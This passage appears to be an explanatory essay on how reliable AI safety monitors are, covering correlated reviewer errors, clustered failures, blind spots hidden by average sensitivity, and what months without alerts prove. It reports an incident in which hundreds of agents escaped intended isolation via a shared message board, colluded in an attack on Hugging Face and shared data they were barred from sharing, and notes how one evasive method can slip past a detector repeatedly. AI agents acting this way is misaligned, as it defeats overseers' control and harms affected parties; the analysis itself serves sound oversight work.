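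A detector and a reviewer may make the same errors if they are similar models that learned from similar text. Suppose each misses 10% of events and both examine every case. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same events. Adding copies of the same reviewer may catch few additional events. A developer can measure the overlap by giving the reviewer events that the detector has missed.

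OpenAI has tested one AI reviewer on the attack itself. The reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and checks actions that need special permission before the agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging because an attack with many steps gives the reviewer many chances to catch it. But OpenAI gives no false-positive rate with the result, so readers can't calculate how many ordinary tasks the reviewer would interrupt for each attack it caught.

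### Failures that repeat

Finding one failure of an AI model can let its developer fix the fault in every copy, whereas finding one patient's cancer does not cure anyone else. Suppose a correct alert is worth 50 needless checks for the one failure it finds. If it also lets the developer prevent nine more failures, it is worth about 500 checks, and the lowest positive predictive value that justifies checking alerts falls from 2% to 0.2%.

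Repetition also gives a weak detector more chances. A detector with 30% sensitivity misses ten independent instances of a failure with a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so it catches at least one of them 97% of the time. However, an average sensitivity of 30% can arise in other ways:

| How the detector reaches an average sensitivity of 30% | Chance of catching at least one of ten instances |
|---|---|
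| It has a 30% chance of catching each instance, independently | 97% |
| It catches 60% of instances of half the kinds of failure, and none of the rest | 50% |
| It always catches 30% of the kinds of failure, and never the rest | 30% |

The calculation assumes that all ten instances are of the same kind and that every kind is equally common. A benchmark that reports only the average can't distinguish these detectors. If a detector can't detect a kind of failure, it will miss every instance of it, whether there are ten or ten thousand.

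*PreAct-Bench* found something close to this blindness in Qwen3Guard, a family of models for flagging harmful text. The three sizes tested had average F1 scores between 0.18 and 0.26. A rule that flagged every plan would have scored 0.67, because half of the plans were unethical. On plans from daily life, the two larger models scored 0.039, the same as a detector that caught 2 of 100 unethical plans and raised no false alerts. The researchers attribute the poor results to training on openly harmful examples.

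A detector can also miss some dangers entirely because of the unit it examines. OpenAI notes that a conversation may look harmless unless you know what the same person said in an earlier one. A detector that examines each conversation separately can't detect a danger that appears only when conversations are combined, however often that danger occurs.

The Hugging Face attack shows how strongly failures can cluster. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR, roughly 1,200 found a shared message board, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. The participation rate across all the agents launched would be a few percent at most, which would poorly predict the behavior of either the agents on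 the board or those that never found it.

The tasks clustered too. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. Monitoring agents with unsolved tasks more closely would have been a good use of reviewers' time, although the right group is much easier to identify after the attack than before it.

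Even a detector with 1% sensitivity would almost certainly flag at least one of 700 attackers if its errors were independent. Independence is doubtful for agents that share methods, because a method that evades the detector once may evade it hundreds of times.

Clustering also makes a period without failures less informative. Suppose 30,000 agents finish their work and a perfect detector finds no failures. If agents fail independently, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.01%. But if the agents came from 30 test runs and failures come in outbreaks that affect a whole run, there are only 30 independent observations, and by the same rule up to 10% of runs could have an outbreak.

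### What a quiet monitor shows

Months without a confirmed serious alert may or may not be a sign that a company's model is safe, depending on how much its monitor misses. At the running example's rates, a billion interactions contain a million events. The detector raises about ten million false alerts, flags 900,000 of the events and misses the other 100,000. The NPV is still 99.99%. OpenAI refers to hundreds of millions of safe ChatGPT interactions every day, so a service of that size could reach a billion in less than a week.

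Most of the 100,000 missed events might do little harm, while one might be a catastrophe. Suppose 99,999 of them cost $10 each and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $10,000, which is a thousand times the cost of nearly every event but only 1/100,000 of the cost of the catastrophe. An auditor who examined 1,000 of the missed events at random would have a 99% chance of not seeing the catastrophe.

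Counting events can hide a growing danger for the same reason. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that led the Hugging Face attack and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, had risen sharply.

Even so, a quiet monitor is evidence of safety if somebody has measured its sensitivity to the failure in question. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a fault which would have caused ten failures during the past month. The company has investigated every alert and confirmed none. How far this lowers the chance of a fault depends on the monitor:

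| What is known about the monitor | Chance of a fault after a quiet month |
|---|---|
| It catches 30% of such failures, independently | 0.3% |
| It is blind to them | 10% |
| Either of these is equally likely | 5.4% |

Even a sensitivity of 30% makes the fault very unlikely. But if the monitor may be unable to detect the fault at all, waiting longer hardly helps. After a hundred possible failures, the chance in the last row would still be 5.3%, because almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the monitor works.

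Testing the monitor on known failures of this kind can remove much of that doubt. If it catches 30 out of 100, its sensitivity is probably at least 21%, and even at 21% the chance of a fault after a month without alerts is about 1%. This requires that the test failures resemble those that would occur in use, and that the monitor catches or misses each repeated failure independently. It also assumes that the fault would have caused ten failures that month. If it would have caused only one, a monitor with 30% sensitivity would lower the chance of a fault only from 10% to 7%.
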